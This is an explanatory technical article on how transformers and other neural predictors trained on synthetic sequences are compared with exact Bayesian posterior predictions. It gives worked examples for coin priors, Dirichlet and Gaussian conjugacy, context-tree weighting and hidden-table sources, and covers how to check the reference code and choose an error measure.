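# How neural predictors are tested against exact Bayesian posteriors

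## What is being compared when a network is tested against a Bayesian posterior?

A neural predictor is a neural network that takes a sequence of observations and forecasts the next one. Language models are the most familiar example, and their observations are pieces of words. Nobody can state the best possible forecast of the next word in an English text, because nobody can write down the process that produces English. Researchers who want to know how close a network comes to the best possible forecast therefore train it on artificial data from a random process they have fully specified. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, then gives the best forecast for every input, and the researchers can compare the network's forecast with it.

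The simplest such process is tossing a coin. For each training sequence, a program picks a bias $\theta$, the probability of heads, uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and then tosses a coin with that bias many times. The bias is the *latent task*, the hidden quantity that governs one sequence's data, and the distribution it is drawn from is the *training prior*. The network receives the tosses but never the bias, and after every toss it outputs a probability that the next one will be heads. The tosses so far are its *context*, which contains $n$ tosses, $k$ of them heads. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) and *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) both trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on exactly this process.

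### The Bayesian prediction for a coin

Under a coin of bias $\theta$, a particular run with $k$ heads and $n-k$ tails has probability $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. The prior is flat, so the *posterior*, the distribution over biases given the context, is proportional to the same expression. Statisticians call it a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$. To forecast the next toss, average the probability of heads over the posterior:

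$$\Pr(\text{heads}\mid k,n)=\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{k+1}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}=\frac{(k+1)!\,(n-k)!\,/\,(n+2)!}{k!\,(n-k)!\,/\,(n+1)!}=\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

The *posterior predictive distribution* assigns this probability to heads and the remainder to tails. The formula is Laplace's rule of succession. It pulls the raw share of heads, $k/n$, towards one half, and the pull weakens as the number of tosses grows.

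The posterior and the posterior predictive distribution are easy to confuse. Aswadi and colleagues plot an example with 5 heads in 32 tosses. The posterior is a distribution over the coin's possible biases, Beta(6, 28), which peaks near 0.16. The posterior predictive distribution is determined by a single number, the probability that the next toss is heads, which is 6/34, or about 0.18.

The right forecast depends on the prior as well as the tosses. Feder and Urbanke also used a prior under which every coin has bias 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. The forecast always stays between 0.2 and 0.8, however long a run of heads is.

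| Context | Forecast, uniform prior | Forecast, biases 0.2 or 0.8 | Raw share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.500 | 0.500 | undefined |
| 1 head in 1 toss | 0.667 | 0.680 | 1.000 |
| 3 heads in 4 | 0.667 | 0.765 | 0.750 |
| 5 heads in 5 | 0.857 | 0.799 | 1.000 |
| 5 heads in 32 | 0.176 | 0.200 | 0.156 |

### Why training leads to this prediction

Training only adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss; it doesn't give the network the formula $(k+1)/(n+2)$. The loss is usually log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the observed outcome. A forecast of 0.9 for heads gives a loss of 0.15 bits if the toss lands heads and 3.32 bits if it lands tails.

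Take 600,000 training sequences from the uniform prior. The average of $\theta^3(1-\theta)$ over all biases is 1/20, so about 30,000 of the sequences open with heads, heads, heads, tails. The average of $\theta^4(1-\theta)$ is 1/30, so about 20,000 of those continue with another head. The 30,000 sequences come from coins of many different biases, but they present the network with the same input, and it must return the same forecast $q$ for all of them. Writing $p=2/3$ for the share that continue with heads, the expected loss on this context is

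$$L(q)=-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),\qquad L'(q)=-\frac{p}{q}+\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The derivative is zero only at $q=p$, and the second derivative is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so $q=2/3$ is the only minimum. A forecast of 3/4, the share of heads in the four observed flips, would raise the expected loss by about 0.025 bits per prediction. Laplace's rule also gives $(3+1)/(4+2)=2/3$, because the share of training sequences with a given context that continue with heads is the conditional probability that Bayes' rule computes.

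The total training loss is an average over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. A predictor that can choose its output separately for each context minimises the total by minimising each term. The posterior predictive distribution is therefore the unique minimiser of expected log loss at every context that has positive probability in training. The same argument holds for more than two outcomes, because the excess loss is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) proves the result for contexts made of input-output pairs, and *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a proof in a few lines.

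Many regression experiments use squared error instead, and the network outputs a single number $a$ as its guess at the next value $y$. The derivative of the expected $(y-a)^2$ with respect to $a$ is $2(a-\mathbb{E}[y\mid\text{context}])$, so the expected error is smallest when $a$ equals the mean of the posterior predictive distribution. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, therefore take this *posterior mean prediction* as the ideal output for their networks. For a coin, with heads written as 1 and tails as 0, it is again $(k+1)/(n+2)$, because the mean fully determines a distribution over these two outcomes. For a continuous outcome, the mean leaves out the spread, so the network's guesses give no direct information about how uncertain the forecast should be.

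The two coin priors can be used to check the argument. Feder and Urbanke trained two small transformers of the same design, one on each prior, and ran both on the same sequences, from coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the network trained on the two-point prior was 2.293 bits lower than the other's, with a standard error of 0.015. For the two exact Bayesian predictors, the difference was 2.290 bits. In this comparison, the difference in training priors affected the networks' loss almost exactly as much as Bayes' rule predicts.

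### What the argument assumes

The argument concerns the best of all possible functions from contexts to forecasts. A real network belongs to a limited family of functions and is trained through a finite number of small weight adjustments on a finite sample. Müller and colleagues state in a corollary that the optimum equals the posterior predictive distribution if some setting of the weights reproduces that distribution. Agarwal and colleagues remark that the optimum is the same for every architecture, which leaves open whether a given architecture can represent or learn it. Even if a network has enough capacity, training may not find the right weights.

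In practice, networks don't match the optimal predictions exactly. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on 32 million random linear functions of 20 variables, without noise. Twenty examples are enough to determine such a function, so least squares, the optimal method here, reaches zero error at that point. The transformer's normalised squared error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, which is small but clearly above zero.

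Feder and Urbanke found a larger gap on sequences with hidden structure. Each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of coordinates that evolved independently, and the table linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. They measured the extra loss over a predictor that is given the sequence's true parameters. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor had an extra loss of 0.0378 bits. Two-layer transformers had 0.1430 and 0.1335 bits in two runs, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing. Eight-layer transformers had 0.0402 and 0.0397 bits. The bigger networks also had more training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of capacity from that of training time.

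A network can also differ from the Bayesian forecast on rare or unseen contexts, and more capacity does not fix this, because the training loss weights each context by its frequency. Under the two-point coin prior, ten heads followed by ten tails has probability $0.16^{10}$, about one in ninety million. The correct forecast after that run is exactly one half, since the evidence for the two biases cancels. A network that gave too much weight to recent tosses would get this forecast badly wrong, but the error would add almost nothing to its training loss. Contexts that never occur in training, such as sequences longer than any training sequence, do not constrain the optimum, so any agreement there comes from how the network generalises.

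### A posterior over tasks, not over weights

In the coin test, the posterior is over the coin's bias and the evidence is the context, so the posterior changes with every toss while the network's trained weights stay fixed. The phrase "Bayesian neural network" usually refers to a different method, in which a statistician places a prior on the network's weights, treats the training data as evidence about them, and predicts by averaging over many weight settings. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly claim no posterior over weights. Their claim is about the network's input-output function, which they say returns, for each context, the forecast that averaging over latent tasks would give.

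Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on datasets generated by small random neural networks, so that its forecasts would approximate those of a Bayesian neural network. The latent task here is the set of weights of the small network that generated the data, not the transformer's own weights, which are fixed as in the coin experiment.

A predictor can match the Bayesian forecast perfectly without representing a posterior. A lookup table with the entry $(k+1)/(n+2)$ for every pair of $k$ and $n$ would do so. Feder and Urbanke therefore add that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

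### Where the comparison came from

Pedro Ortega and colleagues argued in 2019 that meta-learning, which means training a network across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one, has Bayes-optimal behaviour as its optimum. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) with recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward. On ten prediction tasks, the networks' forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the exact Bayesian ones. Xie, Liang and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They explained in-context learning, a model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, as inference about a latent concept that the examples share. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023)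 credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. Xie and colleagues assumed that the model fits its training distribution exactly, rather than testing this, and worked out what follows for prompts from a different distribution. A month later, Müller and colleagues introduced a tool for approximate Bayesian prediction, the prior-data fitted network, which is a transformer trained on datasets from a chosen prior so that one pass through it approximates the posterior predictive distribution. Garg and colleagues then asked which classes of functions a transformer can learn in context, and compared it with standard learning algorithms. Panwar and colleagues used the same set-up and compared the transformer with the exact Bayesian predictor where they could compute it.

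### Four decisions in every test

Anyone who runs such a comparison has to choose a reference, a measure, a set of test contexts and some rivals.

The network is compared with a Bayesian prediction under a prior that the experimenter must specify. Mikulik and colleagues used only tasks whose posteriors have simple exact formulas, and drew new tasks throughout training. Other experimenters train on a finite list of tasks drawn beforehand from a broad distribution. As Aswadi and colleagues describe, these studies compute two reference predictions, one with the broad distribution as the prior and one with the list. The list is the actual training prior, so its posterior predictive distribution minimizes the loss, but a trained network's predictions may be closer to those computed from the broad distribution.

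Mikulik and colleagues summed KL divergences over the 20 steps of a sequence, while Garg and colleagues reported squared error against the true function value. Agarwal and colleagues mainly compared the entropies of the two forecasts, which measure how uncertain each forecast is. Different forecasts can have the same entropy, as 0.2 and 0.8 for heads do, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions using KL divergence.

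The choice of test contexts matters because the Bayesian forecast is optimal on average over the training prior, not for every task. If every test coin is fair, a constant forecast of one half has a lower expected loss than the Bayesian forecast $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Feder and Urbanke point out that the network's loss can fall below that of the Bayesian forecast when the experimenter fixes some of the parameters, but that its expected loss cannot when the test tasks come from the training prior.

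Rivals are other algorithms that might account for the same forecasts. Garg and colleagues included two simple ones, averaging over nearest neighbours and a crude estimate of the weights, and both did far worse than the transformer. For the coin, the obvious rival is the raw share of heads, $k/n$. It differs from the Bayesian forecast by 0.083 after 3 heads in 4 tosses but by only 0.0005 after 750 in 1,000, so a network that stays within 0.001 of the Bayesian forecast in the second case could just as well be computing $k/n$.

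## How is the Bayesian prediction computed exactly?

For the coin, the Bayesian prediction was one integral divided by another. The lower integral is the probability of the observed tosses, averaged over all biases, and the upper one is the probability of the same tosses followed by a head. The same division works for any latent task. Let $\pi$ be the training prior and $P(x_{1:n}\mid\tau)$ the probability of the context $x_1,\dots,x_n$ under task $\tau$. Then

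$$Q(x_{1:n})=\int P(x_{1:n}\mid\tau)\,\pi(d\tau),\qquad Q(b\mid x_{1:n})=\frac{Q(x_{1:n}\,b)}{Q(x_{1:n})}.$$

$Q(x_{1:n})$ is the *marginal likelihood* of the context, and $Q(b\mid x_{1:n})$ is the posterior predictive probability that the next observation is $b$. The only difficult step is computing the integral, which runs over every task the prior allows. Experimenters usually choose tasks for which they can compute it.

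### Conjugate priors

A prior is *conjugate* when the posterior always belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior, so that an update only changes a few numbers. The Beta distribution plays this role for a coin. For a die with $d$ faces it is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter $\alpha_b$ per face. After $k$ rolls, of which $m_b$ showed face $b$,

$$\Pr(\text{next roll}=b)=\frac{m_b+\alpha_b}{k+\sum_c\alpha_c}.$$

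With every $\alpha_b$ equal to 1, the prior is flat and the formula is Laplace's rule for $d$ outcomes.

Dirichlet counts also work for Markov chains, in which the distribution of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Aswadi and colleagues draw each row of the chain's transition matrix independently from a flat Dirichlet prior, so only the transitions out of the current symbol matter. With three symbols and the context A B A C A B A, B has followed A twice and C has followed it once, so the forecast is 1/6 for A, 3/6 for B and 2/6 for C. The computation needs only one table of counts and one look-up per prediction.

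Linear regression with Gaussian noise is conjugate too. Let $y=wx+\text{noise}$, with prior $w\sim N(0,1)$ and noise variance 0.25, and let the context be the single pair $x=1$, $y=1$. Precisions, the reciprocals of variances, add up. The prior contributes 1 and the observation contributes $x^2/0.25=4$, so the posterior precision is 5 and the posterior variance is 0.2. The posterior mean is that variance times $xy/0.25$, which is $0.2\times4=0.8$. At the query $x=2$, the predictive mean is $2\times0.8=1.6$ and the predictive variance is $2^2\times0.2+0.25=1.05$. The first term of the variance comes from uncertainty about $w$ and the second from noise in the new outcome. The variance for the noise-free value $wx$ leaves out the second term, so it is 0.8.

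For $D$ inputs, put the observed inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outcomes in a vector $y$. The posterior mean and covariance of the weights are

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^\top y,\qquad C=\sigma^2(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}.$$

The first expression is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$. Solving the system takes on the order of $D^3$ operations, which is negligible for the 8 or 20 inputs of typical experiments. The outcomes $y$ do not appear in $C$, so if the observed pair had been $(1,3)$, the posterior mean would have been 2.4 but the variance would still have been 0.2. Raj and Reddy (2026) point out in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* that this independence from the outcomes is specific to Gaussian priors. A forecast whose spread changed with the observed outcomes would be wrong here, though it could be right under another prior.

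### Adding up a list of tasks

If the prior is a finite list of tasks, the integral becomes a sum, and no conjugacy is needed. For example, training might use only three tasks, with weights $-1$, $0.5$ and $2$, equally often. With the same pair $(1,1)$ and noise variance of 0.25 as before, each task's likelihood is proportional to $\exp(-(y-wx)^2/2\sigma^2)$, which gives $e^{-8}$, $e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{-2}$. Dividing by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.0005, 0.817 and 0.182. The average weight is 0.773, so the predictive mean at $x=2$ is 1.55, close to the 1.6 from the Gaussian prior. The full predictive distributions look quite different, because the one from the three-task prior has separate peaks at 1 and 4.

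With $M$ tasks, each new observation requires $M$ likelihood evaluations. A computer can easily handle tens of thousands of tasks, but multiplying the likelihoods directly fails on long contexts because double-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about $5\times10^{-324}$. If a task gives each of 64 symbols probability 1/64, the likelihood of a context falls below that limit after 180 symbols and is stored as zero. Once every task's likelihood is stored as zero, computing the posterior means dividing zero by zero.

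The remedy is to add logarithms instead. Write $\ell_i$ for the log of task $i$'s prior probability times its likelihood, and $\ell_{\max}$ for the largest of these. Then

$$\log\sum_i e^{\ell_i}=\ell_{\max}+\log\sum_i e^{\ell_i-\ell_{\max}}.$$

If two tasks have $\ell_1=-4000$ and $\ell_2=-4002$, then $e^{\ell_1}$ and $e^{\ell_2}$ both underflow to zero if computed directly. Subtracting the maximum first changes the exponents to 0 and $-2$, and normalizing the exponentials gives posterior probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119.

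### Recursions over hypotheses too numerous to list

Suppose a dealer has two coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, picks one at random to start, and swaps coins with probability 0.1 after each toss. After 20 tosses there are $2^{20}$, about a million, possible sequences of coins. This is a *hidden Markov model*, and the standard way to sum over its hidden sequences is the forward algorithm. For each hidden state $j$, it stores $a_t(j)$, the joint probability of the first $t$ observations and of being in state $j$ at time $t$. With $A_{ij}$ for the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$,

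$$a_t(j)=P(x_t\mid j)\sum_i a_{t-1}(i)\,A_{ij}.$$

The recursion merges all paths that end in the same state, because the probabilities of what happens next are the same for each. After one head, the stored numbers are 0.4 for the 0.8 coin and 0.1 for the other. After a second head, they are 0.296 and 0.026. The probability of a third head, allowing for one more possible swap, is 0.701. If the dealer had kept one coin throughout, it would be 0.765. With $S$ hidden states, each observation requires about $S^2$ multiplications.

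The forward algorithm assumes that the swapping probability and the biases are known. If training instead draws them from a finite list for each sequence, one can run the algorithm once per candidate and add up the results as before. If the prior over them is continuous, the sum becomes an integral, which generally has no usable closed form.

A recursion can cover a much larger set of sources. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) used binary sequences from variable-order Markov sources, in which the number of past symbols that matter depends on what those symbols are. A binary tree describes each source. A path from the root takes the branch for the latest symbol, then the branch for the symbol before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf. Each leaf has its own coin, which generates the next symbol when the path ends there. To draw a source, the sampler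 starts with a single leaf and splits each leaf with probability one half, down to a maximum depth of 24. The number of possible trees has about three million digits. The sampler then draws the bias of each leaf's coin from a Beta(½, ½) distribution.

*Context-tree weighting*, which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995 as a method of data compression, sums over all of them. For each string $s$ of recent symbols, let $a_s$ and $b_s$ count the zeros and ones that have followed $s$. Let $K(a_s,b_s)$ be the marginal likelihood of those symbols under a single coin with the Beta(½, ½) prior. The recursion is

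$$P_s=\tfrac12K(a_s,b_s)+\tfrac12P_{0s}P_{1s},$$

with $P_s=K(a_s,b_s)$ at the maximum depth. The first term covers trees that stop at $s$. The second covers trees that split there, and it is a product because the two branches have independent coins. The value at the root is the marginal likelihood of the whole sequence.

With a maximum depth of 1 there are only two trees, so the sum is easy to do by hand. For the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, we treat the symbol before the first as a 0, as Grau-Moya and colleagues do. Under a single coin, two zeros and two ones have marginal likelihood 0.0234. Under the split tree, the coin used after a 0 produced one zero and two ones, and the coin used after a 1 produced one zero, which gives $0.0625\times0.5=0.0313$. The odds are 4 to 3 for the split tree. The next symbol follows a 1, so the probability that it is 0 is 1/2 under the single coin and 3/4 under the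 split tree. Weighting these by the odds gives a probability of 9/14, or 0.643.

A new symbol changes the counts only along one path from the root to the maximum depth, so an update at depth 24 changes 25 nodes. This made it practical for Grau-Moya and colleagues to compute the exact predictions for 6,000 test sequences of 256 symbols and compare their networks with them.

The weights of one half in the recursion come from the sampler's default splitting probability. Grau-Moya and colleagues mention that one can change this probability to get larger trees. The recursion then has to change to match. At the default setting, half of the trees are a single leaf, which makes the sequence an ordinary run of coin tosses. An average over the prior is therefore less informative about long memory than the depth of 24 suggests. Grau-Moya and colleagues also break the results down by tree depth.

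### Mixtures of families

Sometimes the kind of task is itself uncertain. If family $f$ has prior probability $\pi_f$ and marginal likelihood $Q_f$, the prediction is a weighted average of the families' own predictions:

$$Q(b\mid x_{1:n})=\sum_f w_f\,Q_f(b\mid x_{1:n}),\qquad w_f=\frac{\pi_f\,Q_f(x_{1:n})}{\sum_g\pi_g\,Q_g(x_{1:n})}.$$

Suppose each coin's bias is drawn with equal probability from the two-point prior (0.2 or 0.8) or the uniform prior. After 20 heads in a row, the uniform family has posterior weight 0.89 and the forecast for another head is 0.938, whereas the two-point family alone can't give a forecast above 0.8. After 10 heads in 50 tosses, the two-point family has posterior weight 0.78.

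The second case shows why the weights must use marginal likelihoods rather than each family's best fit. The best-fitting bias in both families is 0.2, so the best fits tie. The two-point family has the higher marginal likelihood because it puts half its prior probability on that bias, while the uniform prior spreads its probability over many biases that fit badly.

Feder and Urbanke use this formula for a mixture of three families of 64-symbol Markov chains. Two of the three can produce many of the same transition matrices, so the weights might not concentrate on one family even with unlimited data. Using only the most probable family would not give the Bayesian prediction.

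### A hard case: the hidden table

Computing the exact prediction takes more work for Feder and Urbanke's source, which has 16 symbols and a hidden table of coordinate pairs. The first coordinate has 2 possible values and the second has 8, and each follows its own Markov chain. The table and the two transition matrices change with every sequence, and the rows of the matrices have flat Dirichlet priors. The latent task therefore has a continuous part, the matrices, and a discrete part, the table.

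Start by guessing a table $\sigma$. It turns the symbols into two coordinate sequences, and one can count the transitions in each. Conjugacy removes the matrices. If a row with $d$ entries has transition counts $m_b$, integrating over the row gives a ratio of factorials, and the marginal likelihood under the guess is a product over all ten rows (two for the first chain and eight for the second):

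$$Q_\sigma(x_{1:n})=\frac1{16}\prod_{\text{rows}}\frac{(d-1)!\,\prod_b m_b!}{(d-1+\sum_b m_b)!}.$$

The factor 1/16 is the probability of the first symbol. For a given table, the forecast for the next symbol is the product of two Laplace forecasts, one per coordinate. The Bayesian prediction is the average of these forecasts over all tables, with weights proportional to $Q_\sigma$.

There are 16! ways to fill the table, about 21 trillion. Renaming the values of a coordinate doesn't change the prediction, so that count includes each distinct arrangement $2!\times8!$ times. Feder and Urbanke sum over all 259,459,200 distinct arrangements, so the result is exact apart from rounding. An 8 × 8 table, which they use only with a known encoding, would have about $4\times10^{79}$ distinct arrangements.

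In a 2 × 2 version, four symbols fill the table and only the choice of symbol diagonally opposite A matters, which leaves three arrangements to consider. Suppose the context is A B A B. If C or D is opposite A, then A and B share one coordinate, which stays constant while the other alternates. The constant chain has marginal likelihood 1/4 and the alternating chain 1/6, for a product of 1/24. If B is opposite A, both chains alternate and the product is 1/36.

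| Symbol opposite A | Posterior probability | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C | Next is D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.250 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| C | 0.375 | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| D | 0.375 | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Bayesian average | | 0.511 | 0.228 | 0.131 | 0.131 |

A predictor that treated the four symbols as unrelated would assign probability 0.4 to A and 0.2 each to B, C and D. The Bayesian average ranks B above C and D, although B has never followed B in this context.

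In two of their other sources, all rows of the matrix share a quantity, so one has to multiply the row probabilities for each value of that quantity before averaging over its values. For example, suppose a coin has bias 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and is tossed twice. Averaging the products gives two heads a probability of $(0.04+0.64)/2=0.34$. Multiplying the averages gives 0.25, which is the answer for two unrelated coins. A program that multiplied the averages would still produce valid probabilities, but it would ignore the information that one row gives about another.

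These sources also use a more concentrated prior for the rows. To draw a row, the sampler takes several flat Dirichlet vectors, multiplies them entry by entry and rescales the result so that it sums to one. The rescaling divides by a sum $S$ over all the entries, so the integral no longer separates. Feder and Urbanke get around this with the identity

$$\frac1{S^k}=\frac1{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^\infty s^{k-1}e^{-sS}\,ds.$$

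The exponential of a sum is a product with one factor per entry, so the high-dimensional integral reduces to a single integral over $s$. This integral is evaluated on a fine grid. In 198 test cases, widening the grid and halving its spacing changed the log probabilities by less than $9\times10^{-12}$ bits.

The hardest of their sources has a hidden frequency ranking of 64 symbols. For contexts of up to four symbols, they can sum over the rankings exactly, because only the pattern of equal symbols matters and four positions have only 15 such patterns. For contexts of 16 symbols or more, they sample the rankings and give each average a numerical error allowance, which they keep separate from the statistical error due to the limited number of test sequences. They accept an average only if its allowance is below both 0.0033 bits and a quarter of the statistical standard error. For contexts of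 64 symbols, the largest allowance was 0.0017 bits, which is small but not negligible compared with their best networks' largest gap to Bayes at that length, 0.0066 bits.

### What the reference has to know

Even a correctly calculated Bayesian prediction is the wrong reference if it uses different information from the network. Both should have the kind of source and its prior, which the network can learn in training, and the context, but nothing else about the sequence. For the hidden table, Feder and Urbanke also ran a predictor that was given the table. Over 1,024 predictions, its total loss was 27.50 bits lower than the Bayesian predictor's. No network can have the table at the start, so using this predictor as the reference would overstate a network's shortfall by 27.5 bits. A reference with too little information, such as the Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing, would understate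 the shortfall, and beating it shows only that the pairing is useful.

Feder and Urbanke do not score the first symbol of a sequence, but in the source with the hidden ranking that symbol is still evidence about the ranking, so the calculation has to include its probability.

The exact prediction must also take the same form as the network's output. Aswadi and colleagues use a transformer that returns a probability for each item in a list, so they divide the regression outcomes into a finite set of values and discretise the Gaussian distribution to match. In the worked regression, the forecast was a Gaussian with mean 1.6 and variance 1.05. Its density at 1.6 is 0.389, but a network's probability for an outcome between 1.5 and 2 must be compared with the Gaussian's probability for that interval, which is 0.191. If the network also receives rounded outcomes in its context, the exact posterior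 has to condition on intervals and is no longer quite Gaussian.

### Two priors for one experiment

When training uses a finite list of tasks, either the list or the distribution that generated it can reasonably serve as the prior. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this case with 8 inputs, up to 16 examples per sequence and noise variance 0.25. Before training, they drew $M$ weight vectors from a standard Gaussian. Every training sequence then used one of those vectors, with new inputs and new noise. The reference prediction is the sum over the $M$ tasks if the prior is the list, and ridge regression with penalty 0.25 if the prior is the Gaussian. Aswadi and colleagues call these priors "memorizing" and "generalizing", respectively.

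Ridge regression and the sum over tasks can disagree even after many examples. Suppose the list of weights is $-1$, $0.5$ and $2$, but the true weight is 1.2. As examples accumulate, the ridge estimate approaches 1.2, while the posterior over the list concentrates on 0.5, the nearest available weight. For a task on the list, the sum over tasks is more accurate because it soon identifies the exact weight, while ridge regression is still averaging out the noise.

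When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformers of Raventós and colleagues had almost the same error as the list predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards ridge regression, and they reached it with far fewer tasks than the list predictor needed. More training data brought their predictions closer to the list predictor at up to $2^{14}$ tasks, but closer to ridge regression from $2^{15}$ tasks onwards. Limited exposure to each task does not obviously explain the move towards ridge regression, since the standard training run still included about 3,900 sequences per task at $2^{15}$ tasks.

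Whether the network counts as optimal therefore depends on the prior. Under the list, which was the actual training prior, it failed to reach the minimum of its training loss, and Raventós and colleagues call it non-Bayesian in this sense. Its predictions were still close to optimal under the Gaussian prior, even on tasks it had not seen in training. These were small networks from 2023, and the threshold fell with stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and rose with the number of inputs. Any experiment with a finite list involves the same choice of prior. The list is the right reference for testing whether training reached its optimum, and the Gaussian for testing whether the network learned the general regression problem. With a long enough list, the two priors give nearly the same predictions, so the comparison can't show which one the network matches better.

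### Checking the code

A bug in the reference computation can look like a flaw in the network, or hide one. The simplest test for such a bug is to check that the predicted probabilities sum to one after every context. Rescaling the probabilities would hide an error, and Feder and Urbanke never do it. They also multiply the one-step predictions along a sequence and compare the product with the marginal likelihood computed in a single calculation. For the mixture of three families, the two agreed to within $7.1\times10^{-12}$ bits on 24 short sequences.

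The next test is to compute the answer by brute force. Feder and Urbanke enumerated every binary sequence of up to eight tosses and confirmed their formulas for the coin predictors' expected loss to within $1.3\times10^{-15}$ bits. The other methods can also be checked on small cases. Context-tree weighting at depth 2 covers only five trees, the forward algorithm can be checked against all 1,024 coin sequences for ten tosses, and a fine grid over $w$ reproduces the worked regression.

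Comparing the reference with a brute-force calculation won't reveal a wrong prior if both programs use it. To detect one, an experimenter can draw fresh data from the training generator and look for a predictor that outperforms the reference. If the prior is correct, no predictor will do so except by chance. A trained network is a good candidate because it learned from the generator's output and doesn't depend on the experimenter's description of the generator.

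If the generator draws biases uniformly but the reference mistakenly uses a Beta(½, ½) prior, the reference forecasts 0.75 after one head instead of the correct 0.667. This raises the expected loss by 0.025 bits per prediction. Comparison with a network that had learned the correct forecast would reveal the error, at three standard errors, in about 1,100 sequences. The error is easiest to detect in short contexts because the influence of the prior fades as tosses accumulate.

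A network's loss can also fall below the reference's for harmless reasons. Feder and Urbanke's transformer for the uniform coin prior beat the exact predictor by 0.0002 bits over 256 predictions, but the standard error was 0.0014, so the difference is noise. Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on the output of random computer programs, where the ideal predictor is uncomputable, and used a loose upper bound on its loss as the baseline. All of those networks had a lower loss than the baseline, which does not point to a bug because the ideal predictor's loss could be lower still.

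## Which squared-error measure shows the distance from the Bayesian prediction?

When a network outputs a single number, there are two ways to measure how far it is from the posterior mean prediction. The first, called the gap to Bayes, is the network's mean squared error on the outcomes minus that of the posterior mean. The second is the average squared difference between the two predictions, which doesn't depend on the outcomes. If the test data come from the training prior, both measures have the same expected value, but the second usually needs far fewer test prompts. A prompt is a context plus, in regression, the input whose outcome the network must predict.

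### Why the two measures agree

For a given prompt, let $f$ be the network's prediction, $m$ the posterior mean prediction and $y$ the outcome. Writing $y-f$ as $(y-m)-(f-m)$ and squaring gives

$$(y-f)^2=(y-m)^2-2(f-m)(y-m)+(f-m)^2.$$

Now average over all outcomes that could follow this prompt. Both $f$ and $m$ depend only on the prompt, so they stay fixed. The outcome has mean $m$, so the middle term averages to zero. Averaging over prompts as well gives

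$$\mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(y-m)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(f-m)^2].$$

For example, under a uniform prior, the Bayesian forecast for heads after 3 heads in 4 tosses is 2/3. If a network outputs 0.70, its expected squared error is $\frac23(0.30)^2+\frac13(0.70)^2=0.2233$, compared with 0.2222 for the Bayesian forecast. The difference is $(0.70-\frac23)^2$, or about 0.0011.

The identity holds regardless of the shape of the noise or the quality of the network. It also holds for each prompt separately, so an experimenter can restrict the test to some prompts, such as those with at least eight heads in ten tosses, as long as the choice depends only on the prompt and not on the hidden bias or the outcome.

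### Avoidable and unavoidable error

The same algebra splits a network's total error into a part that better training could remove and a part that no predictor can avoid. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, call the first part the Bayes gap and the second the posterior variance. They measure error against the noise-free function value, so the two parts add up to the total. Measuring it against noisy outcomes would add a third part, the noise variance.

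The worked regression had a posterior mean prediction of 1.6 at the query, a posterior variance of 0.8 for the noise-free value, and a noise variance of 0.25. If a network predicts 1.7, its expected squared error is $0.8+0.01=0.81$ against the noise-free value and $0.8+0.25+0.01=1.06$ against the noisy outcome. Both errors exceed those of the posterior mean by 0.01, the squared difference between 1.7 and 1.6.

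The posterior variance is the same for every predictor, so only the gap depends on the network. Because the variance falls on average as the context grows, a nearly perfect network with a short context can have a higher total error than a poor network with a long one.

Wakayama and Suzuki trained a transformer on a mixture of two kinds of regression with five inputs, for which they could compute the posterior mean exactly. They estimated the gap between the transformer's predictions and this mean as the mean squared distance over 1,000 test prompts. After training on 12.8 million prompts, the gap was below 0.01. In smaller runs, with 128 to 8,192 training prompts, it generally shrank as the number or length of the prompts increased.

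### How many prompts each estimate needs

Suppose a network's prediction always differs from the posterior mean by 0.03, and outcomes are Gaussian with variance 1 around the posterior mean. The squared difference is then $0.03^2=0.0009$. We want to estimate it with a standard error of 10% of its value, or 0.00009.

Testing the two predictors on separate sets of prompts is the least efficient method. Each squared error has a variance of about 2, so with $N$ prompts per predictor, the difference between the two mean squared errors has a variance of about $4/N$. Reaching the target takes about 490 million prompts for each predictor.

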